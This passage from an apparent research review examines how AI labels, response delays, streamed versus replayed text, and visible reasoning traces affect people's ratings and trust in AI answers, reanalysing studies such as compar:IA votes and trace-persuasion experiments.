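The AI label also correlated more strongly with perceived effort (−0.39) than with authenticity (−0.16), whereas rated quality correlated more strongly with authenticity (0.60) than with effort (0.46). Readers evidently infer a lot about effort from an AI label, but how genuine a story seems to them is more closely related to how good they think it is.

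The *Online Appendix* describes effort as apparently the best mediator in the next experiment, which varied whether the characters were humans, animals or aliens. The third experiment added robots, and six measures, including effort and authenticity, could each account for the penalty. So the experiments in which Raj and colleagues measured both do not show that authenticity explains the penalty better than effort does. There is more evidence for authenticity because they measured it in eight experiments and effort in three.

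The researchers had other reasons for preferring authenticity as the explanation. It accounted for the penalty every time they measured it, and it remained linked to the ratings after they controlled for every other explanation they measured. They also mention its "intuitive appeal", which is a weaker argument.

Some of the best evidence against a simple effort account comes from experiments by Raj and colleagues that did not ask about effort. In one, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories by human writers. Some were told that a study participant had written the story alone, some that a participant had used an AI model, and some that an AI model had written it. Compared with stories credited to a person alone, appeal was 0.390 points lower for those credited to a person using AI and 0.393 points lower for those credited to AI alone. If readers were adding up human effort, the joint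 work should have scored between the other two. An earlier version of the experiment, which used stories by ChatGPT, also found no significant difference between joint work and AI work.

Effort could still explain this result if readers assumed that a person who uses AI does almost no work. Research on how people judge AI users makes that assumption plausible. In six studies with 3,935 British participants, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*) found that people saw those who used AI for personal messages as lazier, less caring and less authentic, and also thought less of the work itself. Claessens and colleagues argue that low effort matters partly because it signals that someone is being less authentic and cares less about the task.

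If that is right, effort and authenticity are not really competing explanations. If low effort makes the writing seem inauthentic, controlling for authenticity could hide the influence of effort. Similarly, once we know how wet a road is, knowing that it rained may add little to our estimate of the risk of skidding, even though the rain made the road wet.

Mediation analysis cannot show whether lower perceived effort caused readers' lower opinion of the story, since Raj and colleagues randomized only the label. In the experiments that asked about effort, the AI label lowered ratings on every possible explanation they measured, including how meaningful, profound and human the writing seemed. A reader who liked the story less could have marked it down on all of these, so the lower effort scores could be a result of the lower opinion instead of its cause. A better test would be to tell every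 reader that an AI wrote the story and vary only how much work it supposedly did.

None of the 16 experiments did this. *Struggle Premium* addresses the subject more directly, but it was not a controlled test. It reports that effort cues improved people's perceptions of AI-made work, based on a survey of 70 people who saw samples with such cues. No group saw the same samples without the cues, so the survey could not measure how much the cues added. One of its questions also compared human work with visible effort to AI work with no visible process, so the answers could reflect a preference for human makers, for visible effort, or for both.

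### Two AI outputs side by side

Label experiments measure a penalty for AI work relative to human work. When people compare two AI agents, both carry that penalty. Let q be the rating an output would earn on its merits, p the penalty for being AI-made, and e the effort the rater perceives in it. With w as before, the rating is

R = q − p + w × e.

For a slow agent S and a quick agent Q, the difference is

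R(S) − R(Q) = [q(S) − q(Q)] + w × [e(S) − e(Q)].

The penalty p cancels. In the example of the two tax fixes, the outputs are identical, so the first bracket is also zero and only the difference in perceived effort remains. Suppose the programmer sees the slow agent's effort as two points higher, and each point adds 0.1 to a rating. The slow agent then scores 0.2 points more, whether the programmer has a high or low opinion of AI work. If w is zero for machines, the two agents get the same rating.

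A site that hides the models' names therefore doesn't need to worry much about AI labels, as long as voters know that both answers come from AI. Voters could strongly prefer human work in general and still rank the models in the right order, because that preference applies to both answers. But a difference in how much work each model appears to have done could still affect the ranking.

The cancellation is exact only if both outputs incur the same penalty. Two agents with different personas would probably incur similar penalties, because the penalty was hard to change in Raj and colleagues' experiments. They asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty did not differ significantly. Articles about AI's impressive cognitive or emotional abilities did not reliably change it either. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture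 increased the penalty in one experiment, but this result did not replicate in two further experiments, the second of which used an even more human description.

The content of the output is more likely to cause trouble. If readers penalize AI work because it seems inauthentic, they might penalize a warm, personal answer less than a stiff one. This could matter a good deal for a wedding speech but probably less for a tax fix, since Claessens and colleagues found much less disapproval when people used AI for practical tasks such as writing code. Style is also part of the output, so readers who prefer the warmer speech may be judging its quality soundly.

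The label experiments do not measure w for AI work, which is the figure that matters most here. The 0.363 in the table pools readers of AI-labeled and human-labeled stories, so it could combine a strong link for human authors with a weak one for AI. It is also a correlation, and it may be too high if readers who like a story conclude that it took effort. The experiments do not measure k either, because they changed who was credited with the work, not how much work the maker displayed.

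When users score a single agent, there is no second AI output to cancel the penalty for AI work. If they approve of 80% of the agent's work, some of the other 20% may reflect a general dislike of AI work. This would not affect a ranking of agents that are all known to be AIs, but it would distort a comparison with a human programmer whose clients approve of 85%.

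## Do a longer wait and text that unfolds on screen raise ratings of AI answers?

Text that unfolds on screen seems to raise ratings compared with text that appears all at once. On the French site compar:IA, the same answers won 57% of their decisive votes when visitors watched them unfold and 29% when they appeared all at once. The evidence that a longer wait raises ratings is weaker. In one experiment, a pause of several seconds before the first word made a chatbot's answers seem slightly more thoughtful. On compar:IA, though, answers that took longer to finish did not win detectably more votes, and visitors who waited longer asked fewer follow-up questions. These studies tested chatbots and writing tools, not AI agents, which can keep a user waiting for many minutes.

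### A pause before the first word

The time a chatbot takes to answer has two parts. If d is the delay before the first word, L the length of the answer and v the speed at which the text then appears, the whole answer takes

T = d + L / v.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied the delay before the answer appeared and kept the speed of the text fixed. They built a chat page around GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. The page held back each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then displayed it at 25 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). A 500-token answer therefore took 22, 29 or 40 seconds in all. During the delay, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no label indicating that the model was thinking.

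Each of the 240 participants experienced one of the three delays. They used the chatbot for three short tasks that involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become an artist. They then rated the answers on seven scales, each from 1 to 7. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Average usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, but the 20-second group's usefulness rating did not differ significantly from either of the others. The delay had no significant effect on trust, clarity or the other three ratings.

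The effects are small, with ratings of thoughtfulness and usefulness each about 0.3 standard deviations higher after a 9-second wait than after a 2-second wait. With seven ratings tested, one or two could also reach significance by chance. A common safeguard is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007 here. The thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) is right at that threshold, and the usefulness result (p = 0.028) does not meet it.

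Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule is stricter for short delays, since an extra half second of network lag removes someone from the 2-second group but not from the other two. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees that the groups were comparable, though the final groups were almost equal in size and it isn't obvious why people with faster connections would find answers less thoughtful.

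The answers also differed, because participants wrote their own requests. Random assignment should even this out unless the delay changed what people asked. People sent about as many requests whatever the delay, but 12 reported adapting how they used the chatbot, and 7 of them had 20-second delays. One described putting as much information as possible into each request to avoid another wait. Fuller requests may get better answers, so a little of the rise in ratings could come from better answers rather than from the wait making the same answers seem better.

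Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. The most common response, from about 45%, was that it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Another 43 people (about 31%) interpreted the delay as the AI thinking or processing. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) similarly took a chatbot's displayed thinking time as a sign of effort. But those 43 people were only 18% of Tan and colleagues' full sample, and the question could have suggested the idea to some of them, because it listed thoughtfulness among the qualities that the delay might have affected.

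People did not rate the 20-second answers as more thoughtful than the 9-second ones, as they should have if they gave credit in proportion to the time spent. They may instead have marked down the 2-second answers for arriving too quickly to reflect much thought. The experiment had no neutral delay for comparison, so it cannot show whether people penalized haste or rewarded a moderate pause.

In other studies, people judged faster systems more favorably. Chen and colleagues cite Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), who found that people judged an algorithm's predictions as less accurate when it produced them slowly. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. Speed is a real advantage in a service, so people can prefer to use a faster system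 and still think slightly more highly of slower answers.

### A lottery between fresh and stored answers

Chen and colleagues' first study used a feature that compar:IA had introduced to save money. From March 2026, the site stored the models' recent answers to opening requests. When a visitor typed a request that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether to have that model write a new answer or to replay one of its stored answers to that request.

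The site's developers had the software release replays in about fifteen pieces, with short pauses between them, to make them look like live writing. But the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced text. The median replay therefore finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer. Visitors saw the replay appear almost at once while the fresh answer was usually still unfolding.

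Between mid-March and mid-May 2026, the lottery covered 11,699 answers, of which 65% were replays. Some requests and models had more replays than others, so Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same request and allowed for which two models were competing. They estimated

chance that the left answer wins = β × (l − r) + terms for the models, the request and the week,

where l is 1 if the left answer is a replay and 0 if it is fresh, and r is the same for the right answer. If both answers are replays, or neither is, the difference is zero and β plays no part. They counted only decisive votes, meaning those that picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

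The estimate for β was −25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The raw vote shares show the same pattern. In conversations where the lottery covered both answers, the left answer won 50% of decisive votes when both were fresh and 49% when both were replays. When one was fresh and the other a replay, the replay won 26%.

An answer that wins 26% of votes trails by about 1.05 on the Bradley-Terry scale, more than twice the 0.4 in the earlier example of a cue that distorts a ranking. The penalty is smaller when a tie counts as half a win. By that measure, a replay lowered an answer's score by 15.9 points. Replays also made ties about 10 points less likely, so some people who might have called the two answers equal apparently saw a difference and voted against the replay.

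Chen and colleagues could also compare votes on the same text shown live and as a replay, because each stored text had earlier unfolded live for another visitor. The 265 texts with decisive votes in both forms won 57% of those votes live and 29% as replays. The wording was identical, so better wording cannot explain the gap of about 27 points (calculated before rounding). The gap measures inflation in the sense used here, provided that unfolding text acts as an effort cue. This comparison is less strictly random than the first one, because the lottery did not decide which texts would collect votes in both forms, but the two estimates are close.

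Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. They were 23 points less likely to call the same text complete when they saw it as a replay, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. But the labels were optional and people chose them along with their vote, so some may have preferred the live answer first and then picked a label to justify it. The labels may therefore not reflect what people believed about particular facts.

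The lottery covered only requests that people had repeated, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers. Many were short questions, such as the capital of France, where little besides the delivery separates two correct answers. The penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for answers over 1,500, though the estimates for shorter answers were very imprecise and a test for a steady trend with length found nothing significant. The results by length therefore give no evidence that the penalty is smaller for demanding questions with clearly different answers.

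### How much depended on the answer next to it

A replay might lose votes because it appears all at once, or because the other answer draws more attention as it unfolds on screen. Votes can't show which explanation is right, because every vote compares two answers. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which visitors could give to a single answer. When both answers were fresh, an answer received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time and a thumbs-down 1.5%. The table shows how those rates changed in the other combinations, in percentage points.

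| Answer being rated | Answer beside it | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Fresh | −3.0 | +2.1 |
| Replay | Replay | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Fresh | Replay | −1.0 | +0.3 |

A little under half of the penalty remained when both answers were replays and nothing unfolded on the screen. The rest depended on having a fresh answer alongside. The fresh answer didn't gain from the contrast, since its thumbs-up rate was, if anything, slightly lower than when both answers were fresh. These figures rest on few reactions, because visitors used the buttons on only 3.5% of the answers in the lottery, but chance would not easily explain the penalty that remained when both answers were replays.

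The penalty would matter less for rankings if a site displayed every answer in the same way. Two replays carry the same penalty, so it cancels when people compare them, just as a general dislike of AI writing cancels between two AI models. But compar:IA mixed the two kinds of display, so a model whose answers happened to appear as replays more often would have fallen in the ranking even if its answers were no worse.

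### Busy servers as a natural experiment

In their second study, Chen and colleagues examined answers that unfolded on screen but took longer than usual. Comparing fast and slow answers directly would be misleading, because slow answers tend to be longer and often come from models that reason at length before replying. So they first estimated how long each model normally took for a given amount of text and reasoning. They defined an answer's slowness as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual time to this estimate, so a slowness of 0.7 means the answer took about twice as long as usual.

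Slowness could still reflect the content of the answer, since some kinds of text may take longer to write. A natural experiment gets around this problem by using events outside anyone's control that vary the wait almost as a lottery would. Here the events were busy days at the companies that run the models. When a provider's computers are congested, everyone's answers slow down, whatever they asked. Chen and colleagues measured congestion by how slowly the same model had answered other visitors that day, and then estimated

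effect of slowness = (change in outcome per unit of congestion) / (change in slowness per unit of congestion).

For example, one unit of congestion lowered the chance that a visitor asked a follow-up question by 1.8 points and raised slowness by 0.94 units. Dividing 1.8 by 0.94 gives roughly the reported drop of 2.0 points per unit of slowness.

The method works only if congestion is unrelated to who visits the site and what they ask, and if it affects visitors only by making them wait. The evidence for the first condition is good, since requests were not longer on congested days and visitors were not more experienced. The second condition is less certain, because answers contained somewhat less reasoning text on congested days and an overloaded server may also have slowed the rest of the site.

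The study covered 324,029 conversations and 80,205 decisive votes. Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling response time on an answer's chance of winning was −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit but not a moderate penalty. An analysis that ignored which model was on the left found that slower answers were less likely to win, but the result was barely significant.

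A typical difference in congestion added only about 10% to the time an answer took, or 2 seconds for the median 20-second answer. The range for a doubling of that time therefore extrapolates from much smaller slowdowns, and would be wrong if people react differently to long delays.

Waiting did affect whether visitors asked a second question. On average, 23% did, and in the full data the rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower when the first exchange took twice as long. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits ranged from about one minute to nearly two. In the other four fifths, visitors continued at about the same rate whether their typical wait was 10 seconds or 40.

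Votes between two answers can't show the effect of a delay shared by both, because the delay hurts both equally, just as the penalty for AI work does. A site could become much slower and lose visitors while the ranking of its models stayed the same.

In the third study, Chen and colleagues looked for the same loss in everyday use, where nobody is comparing models. They analyzed 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. Congested hours were also busy hours with somewhat different users, so the researchers compared models in use during the same hour. Each unit of slowness caused by congestion made users 1.8 percentage points less likely to send another message, from an average of 39%.

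The WildChat result is harder to apply to current systems because the effect of congestion came mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the estimated effect had the opposite sign and was indistinguishable from zero. Users may also stop because the reply answered their question, and WildChat has no ratings to check this. Together with the compar:IA results, the WildChat result is still reasonable evidence that long waits discourage further use, but it does not show that people think less of slow answers.

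### Does unfolding text look like work, or is it easier to read?

The labor illusion may explain why people gave replays less credit. Visitors can watch a model write a fresh answer, much as Buell and Norton's participants could watch a travel site search, but a replay hides the work and so may seem to have taken less effort.

The rival explanation is that people read an answer more easily when it appears a little at a time. When the whole text arrives at once, they may skim it and miss some of what it says. This could explain why voters called the same text less complete in that case, even if they made no judgment about effort. Both explanations also imply that slowing down an answer that already unfolds on screen should not raise its ratings. The slower answer shows the same amount of work, and a pace below reading speed makes the text no easier to follow.

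Chen and colleagues' data cannot separate the explanations because a replay removed both the sight of the answer being written and the chance to read along. The researchers recorded votes, labels, reactions and later questions, but did not ask visitors how much work they thought the model had done or how easy the text was to follow. Voters could have labeled an answer "superficial" because it seemed effortless or because they had skimmed it. A larger penalty for long answers would not separate the explanations either, since a long answer has both more writing to watch and more text to read.

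Other evidence leans toward easier reading as the explanation. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine they were writers using an AI tool to continue a text. The continuation appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or at 600 words per minute with the characters arriving backwards or in random order. The researchers paired texts and displays at random, so no display had better writing on average. Participants rated comfort and quality on scales from −2 to 2.

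| Display | Reading comfort | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 160 words per minute | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 600 words per minute | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 6,000 words per minute | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Backwards, 600 words per minute | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Random order, 600 words per minute | −0.31 | 0.61 |

The displays rank in the same order in both columns. The best pace was slightly faster than most people read, and many participants said they liked to read along as the text appeared. The slowest display did not receive the highest quality rating, as it should have if visible labor were all that mattered. The backwards and random displays came last even though they took as long as the 600-word display and showed just as much activity, so activity on screen is evidently not enough if people cannot follow it.

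Perceived effort may still contribute. One participant wrote that slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the answer seem more accurate. People may also give credit only for what they recognize as writing, and scrambled letters look more like a malfunction. Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the tool's effort, so their experiment cannot test whether perceived effort affected ratings.

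The effect of pace on perceived quality was also far smaller than the penalty for replays on compar:IA. The gap between 600 and 6,000 words per minute was about 0.17 standard deviations. If people chose between two answers whose perceived quality differed by that much, and their ratings otherwise varied as much as they did in the experiment, they would choose the answer with the better display about 55% of the time. On compar:IA, the fresh answer won 74% of decisive votes against a replay when the lottery covered both. This may be because the two answers there were often nearly equal, so even a weak preference could decide the vote. Users also saw the live answer next to the replay, which made the difference in display hard to miss, whereas Zhou and colleagues' participants saw one text at a time.

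Chen and colleagues describe a study by Jin and Gong (2026), *"Word-by-Word" or "Line-by-Line" presentation?*, which found that people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more immersed. Both displays show the answer being written, so the gain is hard to attribute to visible labor alone. The advantage was also smaller when people needed to understand the content, though we would expect it to be larger if unfolding text mainly helped comprehension. The result therefore fits best with a third explanation, that moving text holds people's attention without necessarily helping them understand it.

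### Why a pause could help while slow writing does not

Tan and colleagues found a small benefit from waiting, and Chen and colleagues found none in the votes. The results are compatible because the studies changed different parts of the response time, T = d + L / v. Tan and colleagues lengthened d, the delay before the first word. The replays on compar:IA made v, the writing speed, so high that the text appeared nearly all at once. Congestion lengthened T through some mixture of a later start and slower writing.

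It is almost impossible to tell from compar:IA's votes whether a pause before the text appears raises ratings. The site shows the two answers together once both models have begun to write, so a late start by one model delays both. If the pause made both answers seem more thoughtful, the gain would cancel in the vote. Chen and colleagues' measure of slowness includes this shared delay, so part of what they measured could not have favored either answer. Their result is therefore better evidence against the idea that slow writing raises ratings than against the idea that a pause does.

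The questions also differed. Tan and colleagues asked participants whether the answers were thoughtful, while compar:IA users chose the better of two answers. Someone can find an answer more thoughtful after a pause without preferring it overall. In Tan and colleagues' study, the delay did not change how well participants thought the answers met their expectations.

The two teams nevertheless give designers different advice. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants might deliberately slow some responses, though they warn that a staged pause can mislead people about how much thought went into an answer. Chen and colleagues see no reason to add delay to make answers seem more thoughtful. The current evidence favors Chen and colleagues' advice for most products. The gain in perceived thoughtfulness was small and came from paid participants with no deadline, whereas the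 drop in follow-up questions came from people using chatbots for their own purposes. On compar:IA, that drop was mostly at waits much longer than 9 seconds, which suggests that a brief pause might do little harm there. But in WildChat, where the median reply took 6 seconds, most of the drop appeared between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, so even a short pause might put some users off.

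## Does visible reasoning make an AI answer seem more correct?

Visible reasoning probably makes people a little more willing to accept an AI's answer. In one experiment with 752 people, participants who knew something the AI didn't still followed its advice 81% of the time when they could read its reasoning, compared with 77% when they saw only a notice that it was thinking. There is much less evidence that this is a labor illusion. Readers responded to what the reasoning contained, and showing them more of it made no detectable difference. These studies tested single answers from language models and simpler decision aids, not AI agents that work through long tasks.

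### Three ways a reasoning trace could raise a rating

Suppose the shop owner who does not read code sees the slow agent's reasoning trace before deciding whether to accept its tax fix. The trace may include the rule that sales tax applies to the price after the discount, which the owner knows to be true. That content gives the owner a good reason to trust the fix. But a trace with the wrong tax rule could sound just as sensible and might persuade an owner who doesn't know the rule. Or the owner may not read the trace at all and just be impressed by how much thinking the agent did.

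The effect of visible reasoning is a labor illusion only if the trace makes an answer seem more correct by signaling effort, rather than by informing or persuading the reader. An informative trace should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A trace that merely persuades or signals effort should make them accept more answers of both kinds. To separate persuasion from signaled effort, researchers would have to keep the display but remove the argument. If the display alone matters, an empty or irrelevant text should raise acceptance about as much as a good argument does.

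### Eight hard problems with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer. They gave high-school graduates math, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment.

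The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had answered the problems. A third saw a short summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. The fourth read a one-sided explanation that a model had written afterward to defend the answer, and the fifth read a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

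People accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw either no explanation or the two-sided explanation, 58.5% with the summary, 64.5% with the full trace and 66.0% with the one-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

Their own figures for the trace do not fit this conclusion. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw no explanation, but the two groups accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate (54.0% and 54.2%). The figures for the one-sided explanation fit somewhat better, since acceptance rose for both right answers (to 74.0%) and wrong ones (to 58.0%).

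The paper also claims that traces increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was lower with the trace (41.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%), which had the highest share of any group. The figures do support a more modest warning, since people who read a full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### Separating good judgment from a habit of saying yes

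Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general. The theory assumes that each answer seems correct to the reader to some degree. Right answers seem more correct on average, but some wrong answers seem more correct than some right ones. The reader accepts any answer that seems correct enough to pass a cutoff.

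Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function z converts each share into a distance on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, measures sensitivity: it is zero if people accept right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as they get better at telling the two apart. The second, c, measures bias: it is zero if people lean neither way, and negative if they lean toward accepting. For the full trace, z(75.0%) is 0.67 and z(54.0%) is 0.10, so d′ is 0.57 and c is −0.39. The table gives the same calculation for every group.

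| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The precision and recall reported in the paper imply slightly different acceptance rates, but the pattern is the same. With those rates, the trace raises d′ from about 0.19 to just under 0.6 and lowers c from about −0.18 to −0.42.

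On these figures, the trace made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also more willing to accept answers. If it had only made them more willing to accept, d′ would have stayed at 0.16, and the same overall rise in acceptance would have meant accepting about 68% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers barely moved because the two effects canceled for those answers.

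People who read the two-sided explanation could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read the trace, but without the trace's added bias toward accepting answers. Both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly, but readers of the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones. The two-sided version is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often would for medical advice.

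Leaning toward acceptance was an error in this experiment because half the answers were wrong and both kinds of mistake counted equally. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, people with a d′ of 0.57 would have done best to accept nearly everything, because their doubts would have been wrong more often than the AI's answers.

### How far these numbers can be trusted

The experiment was too small to show whether the trace informed people, persuaded them or did both. By a rough calculation from the published counts, d′ rose by about 0.4, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5, and c shifted by about 0.2, with a margin of about 0.25. Either change could be due to chance, as could the overall rise in acceptance from 57.3% to 64.5%, which has a margin of nearly 10 points. These calculations treat all judgments as independent, although each person made eight of them.

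The paper's significance tests compare each group only with the two-sided group, so they do not test whether people accepted more wrong answers with the trace than with no explanation. The tests use mixed-effects models, which account for differences between people and between problems. In these models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace as in the two-sided group, and 1.39 times as high with no explanation. There is therefore no sign that the trace made wrong answers more acceptable than no explanation did.

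In the models, the two-sided explanation did better on two tests. Compared with people who read it, people who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging correctly (p = 0.032), and people who read the one-sided explanation had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). But when Palod and colleagues compared the percentages directly, the range of plausible values for each difference included zero. The two-sided explanation is promising, but a larger study should confirm the result before designers rely on it.

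Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which should have made the groups easier to compare, but the paper does not report results for those four separately. The other four were drawn at random, so one group may have received wrong answers that were easier to spot.

People also said that 56.5% of the full traces had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, the lowest share for any type of explanation, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided explanations. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, people accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones when they called the trace helpful. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones.

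This result fits poorly with the labor illusion. An unhelpful trace still displays a lot of work, yet people accepted answers far less often with one than with no trace. Readers seem to have held bad reasoning against the answer, much as visitors to Buell and Norton's dating site rated it lower when a visible search produced a poor match. However, people judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

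### Do readers notice flawed reasoning?

A persuasive reasoning trace would be less dangerous if readers could reliably spot bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can, using 800 people and 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. Every participant saw one scenario with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. Some chains of reasoning were sound. In others, the researchers removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

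| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers noticed contradictions and inventions much more often than missing steps. Their sensitivity (d′), measured against sound reasoning, was about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for inventions, but under 0.8 for missing steps. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning from six AI models that could process images.

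Park and colleagues emphasize that people often trusted flawed reasoning when they agreed with the verdict. Agreement and trust were correlated (0.82), but trust also fell by about one point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invention, so people were not simply rewarding the AI for having reasoned. Because no group saw a verdict without reasoning, the experiment cannot show whether sound reasoning raised agreement. The researchers also asked about errors first, which may have made participants more critical than in ordinary use.

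The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "clearly", cut the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, but did not measurably change agreement or trust. This estimate pools responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so the tone may have made people worse at spotting errors (lower sensitivity, in signal detection terms) or less willing to report any (a change in bias).

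### Do readers understand how the model used its reasoning?

A trace might also mislead people by looking like a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, examined how well readers understand the connections between sentences in a trace. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school math problems. They then deleted a sentence from the trace and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the deleted sentence.

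Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. For each question, they picked which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on, with a hint showing how the later sentence would change. They chose correctly 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help. When at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

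In one example, the trace contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably connect it with the earlier sentence that mentions 60 meters, but according to the deletion test, it depended on a different sentence, which was only a statement that the problem would be broken down. The test can miss information that the model used if the same information appears elsewhere. Here, the original problem also mentions the 60 meters, so the model could still find the distance after one mention was deleted.

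Levy and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that people cannot reconstruct a model's process by reading its trace, but it does not show that they can learn nothing from the trace. A reader can check that three sprints of 60 meters make 180 meters without knowing why the model wrote each sentence. In the tax example, the owner could recognize the correct rule even if the agent had settled on its fix before writing the rule down, so the trace would help the owner judge the answer even though it poorly explained how the agent reached it.

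### Does more reasoning earn more trust?

If visible reasoning works by signaling effort, we might expect a longer display to work better than a short one. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants first decided whether to hire each candidate, then saw an AI recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for correct initial and final decisions.

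One group saw only a spinning icon labeled "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group watched one paragraph of reasoning appear word by word, and a third watched a longer version with three arguments. The spinner lasted as long as the one-paragraph reasoning took to appear, so a longer wait cannot explain any difference between the first two groups.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had only scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also received a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. The table shows how often people's final decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

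| Display | Same information as the AI | More information than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is thinking" | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| One paragraph of reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Three arguments | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Visible reasoning raised agreement by 1 to 2 points when the information was equal and by about 4 points when participants knew more. The short and long versions of the reasoning did not differ significantly in either case. The long version showed more work and took longer to appear, with no clear benefit from either.

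This is evidence against the idea that people give credit in proportion to the work they see, though some visible work may still be enough to produce a labor illusion. Buell and Norton's small travel-site test likewise found no clear benefit from searching more sites. In the hiring experiment, however, the reasoning also gave people arguments for the recommendation, which can persuade regardless of apparent effort.

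The displays were well suited to persuasion. For the long version, the researchers had a model rewrite the trace from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the recommendations, as three reasons for the final decision, in the style of someone still working it out. They did not show the raw trace, and real traces may include more hesitation. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of how people read traces, found that repeated self-checks and hesitations made some participants doubt the answer more, though most others felt more confident when they understood how the model had reached it.

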